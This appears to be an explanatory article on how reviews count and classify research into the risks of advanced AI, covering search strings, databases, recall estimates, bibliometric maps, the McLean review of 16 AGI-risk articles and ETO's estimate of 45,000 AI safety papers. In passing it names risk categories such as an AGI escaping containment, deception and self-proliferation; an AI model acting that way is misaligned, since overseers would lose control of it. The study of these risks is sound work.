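# Reviews of research on the risks of advanced AI: how much exists, what is missing and how terms are used

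## How do reviews count and sort research on the dangers of advanced AI?

Advanced AI means AI systems at least as capable as today's best, including hypothetical systems that would match or exceed people at most tasks. Research on the dangers of such systems spans computer science, philosophy, risk analysis and public policy, and much of it appears outside academic journals. Since about 2020, several groups have tried to establish how many papers exist, what they cover and what they leave out.

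Reviews report very different totals. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, by McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), found 16 articles. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated about 45,000 for the years 2018 to 2023. Most of the gap comes from what each group looked for and where. McLean and colleagues looked for journal articles on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI with human-level intelligence or above. ETO looked for anything related to AI safety, including preprints, and trained a machine-learning model to identify it.

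### Which dangers

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists deepfakes, scams and biased outputs among the harms AI already causes. The worst future outcomes it lists include AI-assisted terrorism and a loss of human control over AI systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a category for "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons development, cyberoffense and self-proliferation. These capabilities could cause mass harm if malicious people use them, if a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, or if a system fails.

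Researchers also classify such dangers by severity. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A global catastrophic risk is one that could kill a significant fraction of humanity or severely reduce well-being worldwide. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or something about as bad, such as a permanent global collapse.

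Failures such as a biased hiring tool or a crash in a delivery robot's software differ from these dangers in more than scale. They harm particular people, investigators can examine the cases, and the company can usually repair or withdraw the product. Human extinction has no past cases to examine, and a second attempt at preventing it may not be possible. In practice the boundary is blurry, since work on making today's models predictable may also help with future ones, and each reviewer has to decide how to classify such work.

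### Kinds of review

The oldest kind is the narrative review, in which experts describe the work they consider important. An example from this field is *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which surveys the risks of AGI, ways to prevent them and the public policy of the time. Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review or scoping review?*, call such reviews subjective because they rely heavily on what the author already knows. That can be a strength when important work is missing from databases, but it also makes the length of the reference list a poor measure of the size of the field.

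In a systematic review, reviewers set a precise question and rules in advance, search for everything that meets the rules, appraise it and combine the findings. A scoping review also follows a protocol, but its question is broader and it provides an overview of what exists, generally without the reviewers assessing how trustworthy each study is. Munn and colleagues recommend scoping reviews for finding gaps, clarifying definitions and learning what types of evidence a field has. By that standard, much of what people want to know about AI risk research calls for a scoping review, even where reviewers such as McLean and colleagues call their work systematic.

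Bibliometric analysis is the statistical study of publications through their counts, authors, citations and words. It can handle far more papers than methods that require people to read each one. Jehn and colleagues began with 3,437 documents, which would be a lot for a team to read in full. But the software processes references and words and does not analyze the argument, so a paper that rejects an idea can look much like one that defends it.

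### The steps of a systematic review

Many systematic reviewers report their work under PRISMA, the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses. Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) set out the current version, a checklist of 27 items, in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, and PRISMA (2026) extensions still build on it. They wrote it mainly with trials of health treatments in mind, though many of the items apply more widely. They also warn against using it as a guide to conducting a review or as a test of a review's quality. When a paper on AI risk follows PRISMA, readers should be able to see what the reviewers did, but they can't assume the reviewers did it well.

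Reviewers start with a question and use it to set inclusion criteria, the rules for which papers to keep. For example, "What are the risks associated with AGI?" requires rules for what counts as AGI and what counts as a risk. The reviewers then choose which databases to search. Page and colleagues ask them to name every source and the date of the last search, because the same search a year later will return different results.

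Reviewers then write a search string, the combination of words and logical operators they type into each database. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which followed a different set of guidelines with much the same steps, searched for papers with at least one AI term and one safety term in the title, abstract or keywords. The safety terms were "safe\*", "robust\*" and "align\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. "Align\*" finds papers on value alignment, but also papers that use machine learning to align gene sequences. The search misses a paper about an AI system that deceives its overseers if the title, abstract and keywords contain none of the three stems. Because the choice of terms affects which papers are found, Page and colleagues ask reviewers to report the full string for every database, including any filters.

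The databases overlap, so the reviewers remove duplicates. ETO has to do this by machine for more than 280 million articles, and the *Documentation* for its corpus gives the rules. ETO counts two entries as one article if they match on at least two of these fields: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree, and another rule merges entries from the same year with nearly identical text. A preprint could still be counted twice if its authors rewrote the title, abstract and references before journal publication.

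Reviewers first screen titles and abstracts to discard plainly irrelevant papers, then read the rest in full. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found 2,666 papers in databases and another 117 by following references and citations outward from 11 influential papers (snowball sampling). They kept 383, about one in seven. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, stated no clear need for safe AI, or were too closely tied to one application. Two careful readers could disagree about the last two criteria, which is why Page and colleagues ask reviewers to report how many people screened each paper and whether they worked independently. They also ask reviewers to cite papers that nearly qualified and explain why each was excluded.

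The last step is data extraction, in which the reviewers record the same facts about every paper, such as its year, method and the risks it discusses. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also added their own keywords after reading each text. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias but argue that the effect is minimal with 383 papers. That is a fair defence against random errors, but a large number of papers does not cancel out a consistent bias in the people who label them.

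These records let other people repeat or update the review, according to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*. Readers can't check a narrative review in this way.

### What the databases hold

Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection* covers more than 22,000 journals and has over 101 million records, with contents selected by editors. It consists of ten indexes, including separate ones for conference proceedings and books. According to Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection Overview*, coverage depends on what the user's institution pays for, so two researchers at different universities can run the same search on the same day and get different totals. Since late 2025, the wider Web of Science platform has also carried a separate collection of more than 32 million publications from outside the Core Collection, according to KTU Library's *Research Commons* (2026). The statement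 "We searched Web of Science" is therefore less precise than it was, because it doesn't specify whether the search included this newer collection.

Scopus, Elsevier's database, has passed 100 million items, including 12.9 million conference papers from 167,000 events and 2.64 million preprints, which it has covered since 2021. In March 2023 the *Scopus Content Coverage Guide* (2023) reported 11.7 million conference papers, so the database is growing quickly enough that repeating a search later can give different results.

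OpenAlex is free and much less selective. It takes records from many sources, including arXiv and the medical database PubMed, and tries to match each new record to a work it already has before creating another. OpenAlex (2026) counted 477 million works in January 2026. A rebuild in late 2025 added 190 million of these, including datasets and software. Jehn and colleagues ran their search in July 2024, before the rebuild.

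Even a large database can have poor records. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) looked for Scopus journals in OpenAlex and spot-checked those that seemed to be missing. Over half of the journals checked were there but were described incorrectly. Miura (2025), a user writing to the OpenAlex user group, calculated that about 24% of arXiv's computer science articles were missing. This is only one person's calculation, but a review of AI risk would want to include papers of this kind.

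arXiv itself is an open repository where researchers, mainly in computer science, mathematics and physics, post papers, often before peer review and sometimes without it ever following. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, a study from CSET, worked with about 1.45 million of its papers. Authors label their own papers by subfield and volunteer editors correct the labels, which makes arXiv unusually convenient for testing search methods.

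Reviewers often limit a search to journal articles to ensure quality. This works tolerably in medicine, where a conference abstract is usually a preview of the journal article. In computer science, the refereed conference paper is normally the finished product, and many such papers never go to a journal. The leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accept only 20 to 30% of submissions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that the yearly number of safety papers at these three rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, from what must have been a very small base. A reviewer who searches only for journal articles misses all of these conference papers, although Scopus and Web of Science both index conferences. *The AI risk repository* (2024) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, of which 25 were peer-reviewed articles and the rest were preprints,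 reports and conference papers.

### Recall, precision and the papers nobody found

Recall and precision measure how well a search works. Suppose 100 relevant papers exist, and a search returns 80 papers, of which 60 are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search found, which is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of returned papers that are relevant, which is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Adding terms to a search string usually raises recall and lowers precision.

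Precision is easy to measure by reading the 80 papers, or a sample of them. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the 40 papers that nobody has seen. Schoeberl and colleagues could not calculate recall for a corpus of 72 million publications because no one had labelled the whole corpus by hand.

Researchers tested their search methods on smaller sets of papers whose subject was already known. A search using CSET's hand-picked list of 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords found only 50% of the papers from top AI conferences. On arXiv papers, it reached 62% recall and 79% precision. A classifier trained on arXiv's subject labels did better, with 87% recall and 89% precision. These figures are for AI research in general, which has a fairly settled technical vocabulary. Writers on the dangers of advanced AI use looser and more varied words, so a keyword search for their work probably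 does no better and may do much worse.

When no labelled set exists, two overlapping searches can be used to estimate how many relevant papers there are. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. If search A finds 60 relevant papers, search B finds 50, and 30 appear in both, then A found 60% of B's papers. If B's papers are a fair sample of all the relevant ones, A's recall is about 60% and the total is about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. Together the searches found 80 papers, so they missed about 20.

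The estimate requires the searches to be independent, so a paper found in A must be neither more nor less likely to turn up in B. Real searches seldom meet this condition. Two keyword searches tend to find the same papers, those with conventional titles in well-indexed journals. If the overlap were 40 instead of 30, the estimated total would drop to 75 and A's recall would appear to be 80% instead of the true 60%. Searches of different sources share fewer papers, which makes the estimated total too high. A search of journals and a search of preprints might share only 15 papers, and the formula would then give a total of 200.

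Irrelevant papers in the two sets can also inflate the estimate. In the large corpus, Schoeberl and colleagues found about 2.5 million AI publications by keyword and 2.7 million with the classifier, and 55% of the keyword results were also in the classifier's set. Applying the formula to these figures without correction gives about 4.9 million AI publications. If the precision measured on arXiv held for the whole corpus, and if every paper found by both methods were relevant, the estimate would fall to about 3.5 million. Both methods also use the same titles and abstracts, so they are far from independent, which pulls the estimate below the true figure. The technique is therefore good for showing that a search has missed many papers, but much less reliable for estimating how many.

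### Maps of words, references and authors

Reviewers can sort a corpus, the set of documents they will analyse, by mapping it as a network. The points are words, papers or people, and lines join points that have something in common. Software then looks for clusters, which are groups of points with many strong links to each other and fewer to points outside the group. Much of the work in this field uses VOSviewer, a program from Leiden University.

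A word map joins terms that occur in the same title or abstract. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh made one from the 383 papers in their review, using terms that appeared at least ten times, and found four clusters. Such maps are quick to make and easy to read, but they don't separate different senses of the same term. For example, Jehn and colleagues searched for "existential risk" and had to discard whole clusters of papers that used the phrase in another sense, for instance about a patient's illness.

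Maps of shared references usually rely on bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as more similar the more references they share. This method can link papers that use different words for the same danger, since they may still cite the same work. The simplest version, full counting, measures the link between two papers by the number of references they share. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, object that this gives famous works too much influence. Citing a famous overview links a paper to hundreds of others with which it may have little in common, while citing an obscure article on its exact topic links it to only a few.

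They correct for this with fractional counting. If *n* papers in the corpus cite a reference, that reference adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the link between each pair of them. For example, if four papers, A, B, C and D, all cite a well-known book, the book adds 1/3 to the link between each pair. If only A and B cite a specialised article, it adds 1 to their link. If only B, C and D cite a policy report, it adds 1/2 to the link between each pair of them.

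| Pair | Shared references | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | book, article | 2 | 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 |
| B–C, B–D, C–D | book, report | 2 each | 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 each |
| A–C, A–D | book | 1 each | 1/3 = 0.33 each |

Under full counting, B is as close to C as it is to A, but under fractional counting it is closest to A, because those two papers share a reference that no other paper cites. The formula subtracts one because a paper has no link to itself. Citing the book gives A three links of 1/3, and citing the article gives it one link of 1, so both citations carry the same total weight. Jehn and colleagues, who used fractional counting, describe the divisor more loosely as the number of times that papers in the dataset cite the reference. Taken literally, that divisor would give A's citation of the book a weight of 3/4 and its citation of the article only 1/2.

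People still make many of the decisions in a map like this. Jehn and colleagues dropped documents with few or no shared references, then read titles and abstracts to name the clusters, and voted out those that seemed off topic. They selected 1,105 documents in ten clusters, one of them on AI. Coupling also depends on the database having recorded the references. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) reports very small differences between the three databases for recent publications that all of them hold, although OpenAlex averages only 7.6 linked references per record overall, against 16.9 for Web of Science and 18.7 for Scopus. The more serious problem is that work without a formal reference list, such as many forum posts, cannot appear on a coupling map at all.

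The third sort of map links people, universities or countries that publish together, and it can show whether two research communities collaborate. The choice of counting method matters even more here. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues mapped 750 universities using 1.28 million publications from 2014. National borders seemed to have little effect on who worked with whom under full counting, but under fractional counting most universities grouped with others from their own country. The difference came largely from 702 publications with more than 20 universities each, which made up 0.05% of the total but supplied 62% of the links. Some AI safety publications also have long author lists. One report with 100 authors would add 4,950 links to a full-counting map, as many as 4,950 papers with two authors each.

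## What did a systematic review of risks from artificial general intelligence find?

The total of 16 articles comes from a review by McLean and colleagues, researchers in Australia and Britain. Most of them work in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together and why accidents happen. By 2020 there were plenty of books, reports and blog posts about the dangers of AGI, and they wanted to know how much of this had turned into peer-reviewed research and which risks that research covered. For the review, they assumed that someone will eventually build AGI.

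The review's literature search took place on 26 August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The paper appeared online a year after the search and in a journal issue in 2023, so later writers often cite it as a 2023 paper, which makes it look more recent than it is. Its examples of current AI include Siri, Alexa and Uber's self-driving vehicles.

### From 136 records to 16 articles

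McLean and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) database for records that combined a name for the technology with a term related to safety or risk. The names were "artificial general intelligence", "artificial superintelligence", "strong AI", "technological singularity" and "technological explosion". The safety and risk terms were "safety", "risk\*", "danger\*", "threat\*", "accident\*", "security", "unintended behaviour", "societal impacts" and "value\*". They kept only records in English that were labelled as articles.

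The review included only peer-reviewed journal articles that focused on the risks of AGI. It excluded conference proceedings, books, reviews, editorials, arXiv papers and grey literature (work published outside the usual academic channels). It also excluded commentaries on other people's views and articles that dealt only with present-day AI, only with the engineering of AGI or only with when it might arrive.

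Scopus returned 61 records, Web of Science 58 and the ACM database 17, for a total of 136. Removing 39 duplicates left 97. The reviewers rejected 80 of these on title and abstract, read the other 17 in full and kept 11. They then found 18 more titles in the reference lists of the eligible articles, read those and kept five.

The paper does not report how many people screened the records or whether they worked independently, and some of the screening decisions look borderline. The review excluded commentaries but included philosophical discussions, which make up half of the final 16 items and include a four-page article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Another of the 16, by Goertzel and Pitt, is listed in the references as a chapter in an edited book. If that entry is correct, a strict reading of the criteria would exclude the chapter, leaving 15.

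### What the reviewers counted

Twelve of the 16 articles date from 2017 or later. One of the 16 is a book chapter, and the other 15 come from 12 journals, whose subjects include law, consciousness, sustainability and management. No journal published more than two of them, so a researcher in 2020 had no obvious journal to read to follow the topic.

The 16 articles take different approaches. Barrett and Baum (2017), for example, used fault trees to study how an artificial superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backward to the events that would have to come first. Here they include an AI rapidly becoming far more capable than people, the failure of attempts to contain it, and unsafe goals. If the disaster requires all three, halving the probability of any one, given the others, halves the probability of the disaster. This lets analysts compare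 very different precautions, such as review boards for risky research and work on safer goals. But the probabilities have to come from outside the model, and experts disagree about them. A companion article among the 16 compares the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who differ on whether containment would fail and whether people could make an AGI's goals safe.

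Naudé and Dimitri (2020) treated the race to build AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor bears its own costs but only the winner gets the prize. Their proposals include government purchasing, a tax on AGI, and a second prize, which would give a team just behind the leader something to gain without winning.

Chen and Lee (2019), by contrast, surveyed university students in Taiwan about how highly capable machines would affect 12 kinds of work, from translation to surgery, and about self-driving vehicles and smart homes. The answers are some evidence of what students expect but not of what AGI would do, yet the study counts as much towards the total as the fault-tree model.

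McLean and colleagues sorted the articles by method as follows.

| Method | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical discussion | 8 | Confinement, machine morality, suffering, the race to build AGI and other topics |
| Assessment of existing standards or law | 2 | The risk-management standard ISO 31000; the United Nations |
| Fault trees and influence diagrams | 1 | Routes to a catastrophe |
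| Risk estimates based on expert judgement | 1 | Disagreement between experts |
| Bayesian modelling | 1 | What evidence of two existential risks together implies for survival |
| Diffusion, predator–prey and hostility models | 1 | The spread and control of superintelligence |
| All-pay contest model | 1 | The race to build AGI |
| Questionnaire | 1 | Students' expectations |

Five of the 16 studies used a model, and only one gathered new data from people. None tested a safety method on a working AI system. McLean and colleagues argue that the philosophical half was a necessary start because little is known about the actual risks.

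### Six kinds of risk

The reviewers grouped the risks into six categories. They also related them to a scheme from a 2015 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which sorts precautions by whether they depend on society, on external restrictions on the system or on the system's own design.

| Category | What it covers | Where a precaution would apply |
|---|---|---|
| AGI removing itself from human control | Containment fails during development, or people lose control later | Restrictions around the system |
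| Unsafe goals | People set bad goals, or the system fails to keep its goals safe as it improves itself | Design |
| Development of unsafe AGI | A race to be first leads to poor-quality or unsafe systems | Society |
| Poor ethics, morals and values | The system has no human morals, has the wrong ones or cannot reason about them | Design |
| Inadequate management | Present risk-management methods and laws cannot cope | Society |
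| Existential risks | Dangers to humanity as a whole, including mass suffering | Not assigned |

The first five categories are ways for something to go wrong, and the last, existential catastrophe, is a possible result of any of them. For example, a company might rush its work to beat a rival, give the system a badly chosen goal and then lose control of it, leading to human extinction. That scenario fits four of the six categories. McLean and colleagues allowed an article to belong to several categories and did not publish a count for each, so the review can't show which danger had received the most attention. *The AI risk repository* builds on the list as one of its source frameworks.

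Most of the modelling articles dealt with only one type of precaution. The exception was Barrett and Baum, whose model covers research review boards, containment and goal safety together. The reviewers think such combinations may be necessary because each type of precaution has its own weaknesses.

### The gaps they reported

McLean and colleagues list five shortcomings in the literature: few models, few studies of specific domains, little information about the AGI systems under discussion, few peer-reviewed articles and no agreed terms. These shortcomings partly reflect the literature and partly result from the review's rules for selecting articles. For example, the review excluded articles solely about engineering, which would tend to remove technical work.

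No article in the set dealt with autonomous weapons or healthcare. The reviewers found the military gap worrying, because a 2017 survey by Seth Baum had identified 45 active AGI projects, nine of them with military connections. They suggest that the relevant research is secret or does not focus on risk. Their search may also have missed it, because someone writing about the dangers of autonomous weapons has little reason to use any of the five phrases for AGI.

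The most substantial of the five complaints is about missing detail. Thirteen of the 16 articles discuss AGI in general, without specifying its tasks or goals. Of the other three, one specifies only that the system is malicious. Most formal methods of risk assessment require a description of the tasks and goals, and the more advanced ones also require a description of the surrounding system. An engineer similarly needs to know what kind of machine is being assessed before listing the ways it might fail.

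Because AGI does not exist, any specification of one has to be hypothetical, and the same research group later produced some. McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, analysed a future system for managing road transport. Salmon, Baber and colleagues, in *When tomorrow comes*, addressed the military gap with an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. They described how the whole system would work, then supposed that parts of it and the links between them had failed, and worked out what could follow.

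They identified five categories of risk: poor performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. The last two have no clear counterpart among the review's six categories, which is some evidence that studying a concrete case reveals dangers that people overlook in general discussion. But the list is based on one imagined aircraft, and a different design might produce a different list.

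### How much did the search miss?

The database search found 11 of the 16 articles that the reviewers judged eligible. Its recall was therefore at most 69%, because any eligible article that neither the databases nor the reference lists turned up would lower the figure. Reference lists lead only to older work, so they were little help in finding articles from the months before the search. If the reviewers had reported how many of the 11 also appeared in one another's reference lists, readers could have used the overlap to roughly estimate how many articles were still missing.

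The choice of search terms is part of the problem. The search string omits "alignment" and "existential", although this may have excluded few articles. "Existential" usually comes before "risk" or "threat", which are both in the string, and "value\*" matches "value alignment". But the search would have missed an article whose only relevant terms were "alignment", "control" or "extinction".

The names for the technology are a tighter restriction. The string includes "artificial superintelligence" but not "superintelligence" on its own, "AGI" or "human-level AI". It also uses the unusual phrase "technological explosion" instead of the common term "intelligence explosion", which McLean and colleagues use in their own introduction. *Superintelligence as a cause or cure for risks of astronomical suffering* and *Thinking inside the box: Controlling and using an oracle AI* are two of the articles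 they included. Neither title contains any of the five phrases, so the search could find them only through other parts of their records.

The review may also have missed some articles altogether. In their review of research on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite a 2018 classification of AI-related global catastrophic risks by Turchin and Denkenberger. The article appeared in *AI & Society*, which also published two of the 16. McLean and colleagues may have seen and rejected it, but its title doesn't contain any of their search phrases either.

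### The missing brackets

The search string, as printed, also lacks brackets. It joins the five names with OR and the nine danger words with OR, with a single AND between the two groups. A reader can see what the reviewers meant, but databases follow fixed rules about which operator comes first and may group the terms differently.

According to Clarivate's *Search Operators*, Web of Science processes AND before OR. In the guide's example, "influenza OR flu AND avian" returns every record containing "influenza", plus any containing both "flu" and "avian". Under this rule, the AND in the AGI string connects only "technological explosion" and "safety", and all the other terms stand alone. The search would then return every English article that mentions a risk, a threat, security or a value, even if it has nothing to do with AI.

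Web of Science returned 58 records, so the reviewers can't have run the string as printed. They must have used brackets or separate search boxes and left them out of the paper. Scopus used the opposite order, applying OR before AND, at least as of August 2024 (Elsevier's help page *How can I best use the Advanced search?*). The string works as intended under that rule.

The results therefore look sound on this point, and the fault is in the reporting. It still matters to anyone who wants to repeat the search, especially now. According to University of Galway Library's *Scopus search issue*, Scopus began changing its order of operators in late 2025 to match industry standards and was due to finish in early 2026. If Scopus now processes AND before OR, as Web of Science does, the printed string would return many irrelevant articles there too. The paper also doesn't specify which parts of each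 record the search covered. Scopus searches reference lists as well as titles and abstracts unless the user specifies otherwise, which can change the total considerably.

If the reviewers ran the version of the search they intended, three large databases together held only 97 different English-language journal articles by August 2020 that combined one of those five phrases with one of those nine danger words. This wording was therefore rare in journals, but the search can't show whether the subject was equally rare.

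### Why only journal articles?

McLean and colleagues limited their review to peer-reviewed research because organisations such as the World Health Organization base their advice on it, and some legal and regulatory decisions draw on it. They argue that policymakers may underestimate the danger of AGI if hardly any such research on it exists. They also say that much of the other literature has shaped their own thinking.

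This is a good reason to find out how much peer-reviewed work exists, but not to leave out refereed conference papers, which the reviewers acknowledge are standard in computer science. They conclude that there is a "dearth of peer reviewed literature", but they measured a dearth of journal articles. It is also odd that they searched the ACM database under this rule, since the ACM publishes much of its research in conference proceedings.

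The reviewers' prediction about policymakers has not held up especially well. Bareis and colleagues recount that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke to the European Parliament in September 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, echoing a public statement signed by AI experts and public figures. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had organised the statement. Its prominent signatories seem to have had the influence that the reviewers expected journal articles to have. Officials who have to defend a specific regulation, rather than give a speech, may still want peer-reviewed evidence.

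Bareis and colleagues limited their own review to peer-reviewed work because they expected the indexing standards of Scopus and Web of Science to ensure careful argument. In the 81 papers they read, they reported finding bold claims with little support, speculative probability estimates and poor definitions of AGI. They openly criticize the idea of existential risk from AI, and another team might have judged the same papers more kindly. Even so, their experience is a reason not to treat journal publication as a guarantee of quality.

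### Two earlier surveys

Experts had reviewed these risks before, but without a systematic search. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a 2015 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, lists 314 references. McLean and colleagues found that fewer than a third of them were peer-reviewed journal articles, and that many of those articles were not directly about AI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also asked what people could do about the danger, so their list includes proposals for regulation, confinement and system design. The gap between 314 and 16 therefore does not measure how much the systematic review overlooked. Sotala and Yampolskiy's list still shows that much of the thinking at the time was in books and commentaries.

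*AGI Safety Literature Review*, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter presented at an AI conference in 2018, was meant to be an accessible and up-to-date collection of references. It covered risks and remedies, as well as predictions about when AGI would arrive and what would follow. A newcomer would have learned more about what researchers were trying to build from this survey than from the 16 articles, which emphasized philosophy and risk models.

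Neither survey could have added to the later total. The criteria of McLean and colleagues exclude reviews, and they also exclude conference papers.

### Reviews since 2020

Nobody seems to have repeated or updated the 2020 search, and there is no obvious successor restricted to AGI or superintelligence. *Global Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint from July 2026, covers these subjects, but it is a conceptual review spanning economics, ethics and governance. Recent systematic searches have used broader or different definitions.

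Bareis and colleagues come closest. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for AI together with terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" and "human extinction", and for uncontrolled or "rogue" AI. They deliberately did not require the word "general". They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 110 by reading the abstracts, then to 81 by reading the papers. At least two of the three authors reviewed each paper.

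*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviews large-scale threats to societies or economies, following the definition of systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act. Loss of control is one of its 13 categories, which also include environmental harm and structural discrimination.

| Review | Subject | Initial records | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and colleagues | Risks of AGI, journal articles only | 136 | 16, including 5 from reference lists |
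| Bareis and colleagues | Existential risk from AI, peer-reviewed papers | 233 | 81 |
| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Systemic risks from general-purpose AI | 1,781 | 86 |

Some of the fivefold increase from 16 to 81 in four years is surely growth, given how much attention the subject received after ChatGPT, but the two reviews also used different methods. Bareis and colleagues also accepted some conference papers and book chapters, and they searched for the danger by name instead of the technology. Their search was more efficient too, in that they kept 43% of their distinct records, compared with 11% for the 2020 database search, though part of that difference may come from looser criteria. Separating growth from method would require running one of the two searches again with the other's cut-off date.

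*Solving the Right Problem*, a review now under way by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, takes a different approach to papers that databases miss. The reviewers are asking experts to check their list of candidate documents and submit anything missing, including book chapters and blog posts. They are collecting threat models, meaning accounts of the steps by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They registered their protocol in advance and began by searching academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the intended goals. To be included, a document must develop its own threat model or a way of classifying threat models, not just cite someone else's. The reviewers have not finished screening the candidates, so their total can't yet be compared with the 16.

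## How many AI safety papers are there, and why do the totals differ?

ETO's estimate of about 45,000 papers for 2018 to 2023 is almost 3,000 times McLean and colleagues' total of 16. Over those years the annual number of AI safety papers rose by 312%. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too. The average safety paper had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI paper.

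How much these figures mean depends on the definition behind ETO's machine-learning model and on how often the model is wrong.

### A broad definition with gaps

AI safety has no standard journal or database category, so ETO wrote its own definition with subject experts at CSET. It covers research on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. The definition refers to real-world use because a system that does well in the laboratory may meet different data, different demands or hostile users once people rely on it. If nobody has stated a system's purpose, the annotators assume that its makers do not want outcomes a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as a car killing people.

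| Usually counts | Usually does not count |
|---|---|
| Unwanted bias in AI systems or their training data | Arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| Explainability, meaning ways to make a system's outputs understandable | Research agendas |
| Robustness to unusual or malicious inputs | Most public policy research |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Indirect effects, such as AI destabilising governments |
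| Monitoring, control and testing of systems in use | Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Training for developers and users | Surveys of researchers and bibliometric studies |

A paper on gender bias in a hiring tool and a paper on controlling a superintelligence both count as AI safety papers, but there are far more of the first kind. ETO's 2024 post *The state of global AI safety research* identified some prominent groups of papers in the field, which covered data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

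The 45,000 papers may not include all of the 16, even though they were counted under a broader definition. The right-hand column of the table shows why. For example, the article on the race to build AGI proposes policies to change the competitors' incentives. ETO usually leaves out policy research because it aims to influence other people's incentives and does not deal directly with how to build or deploy safer systems. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* would probably be excluded both as policy research and as an agenda. Work on how AI might slowly undermine democratic government is excluded because the harm is too indirect, although many people would call it a catastrophic risk.

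These choices are defensible for measuring work on making systems safer, but they mean that the number of papers about the dangers of AI could be higher than 45,000. ETO warns that readers mainly concerned with longer-term dangers may have a different body of research in mind.

### From 2,806 annotated papers to 45,000

ETO first identified AI papers using another classifier, trained on arXiv's subject labels. It applied this classifier to papers from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract. A paper counts only if it passes both this classifier and the safety classifier.

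To build the safety classifier, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 potentially relevant papers, many of them from safety-related conferences and workshops, and marked each as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them again, and the two sets of answers agreed 75% of the time. Tossing coins would produce 50% agreement, so this is a modest result, even though the researchers worked at the same institution and used the same written definition.

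The developers next wrote 83 labelling rules, which are rough tests whose results count as votes on whether a paper is about safety. For example, a title containing "adversarial example" might count as a yes vote. Of the rules, 69 looked for words, patterns or dates in a paper's title, abstract, venue or year, and the other 14 used groups of papers with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision on a set of papers reserved for developing them. Each paper received about five votes on average, and the votes conflicted for roughly a tenth of the papers.

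Software then combined the votes into provisional labels for the annotated papers and for 15,000 other AI papers that nobody had annotated. The developers trained the final model on these labels. This method, called weak supervision, lets a small team produce a large training set, but the labels are often wrong. The developers then tested the model against the staff's judgements on papers held back for testing. ETO reports 79.8% recall and 73.1% precision.

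If those percentages held for the whole corpus, about 32,900 of the 45,000 papers would be about safety and 12,100 would not. The model would also have missed about 8,300 safety papers, making the true total about 41,200. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, the total could be fairly accurate even though more than a quarter of the listed papers did not belong.

Part of the measured growth may come from the labelling rules, some of which used the year of publication. The year helps to classify a single paper, since one from 2022 is more likely to be about AI safety than one from 2012. But a rule that favours recent papers also adds some growth to the results. The documentation doesn't give the number of rules that used the year or their influence on the final model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

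### Why a 1% error rate matters

Safety papers are a small share of AI research, which makes them hard to count automatically. Suppose 200 of 10,000 AI papers are about safety. A classifier finds 80% of those 200 but also wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,800 as safety papers.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as safety | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| Rejected | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
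| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels 258 papers as AI safety research, and 98 of those labels are wrong. It mislabels only 1% of the papers on other topics, but there are 9,800 of them. Its precision is therefore 62%, and its total is 29% too high.

If 2,000 of the 10,000 papers are relevant instead, the same classifier finds 1,600 of them and wrongly reports 80 others, so its precision is 95%. Precision measured on a set of papers with a lot of safety research is therefore a poor guide to the classifier's precision on papers in general.

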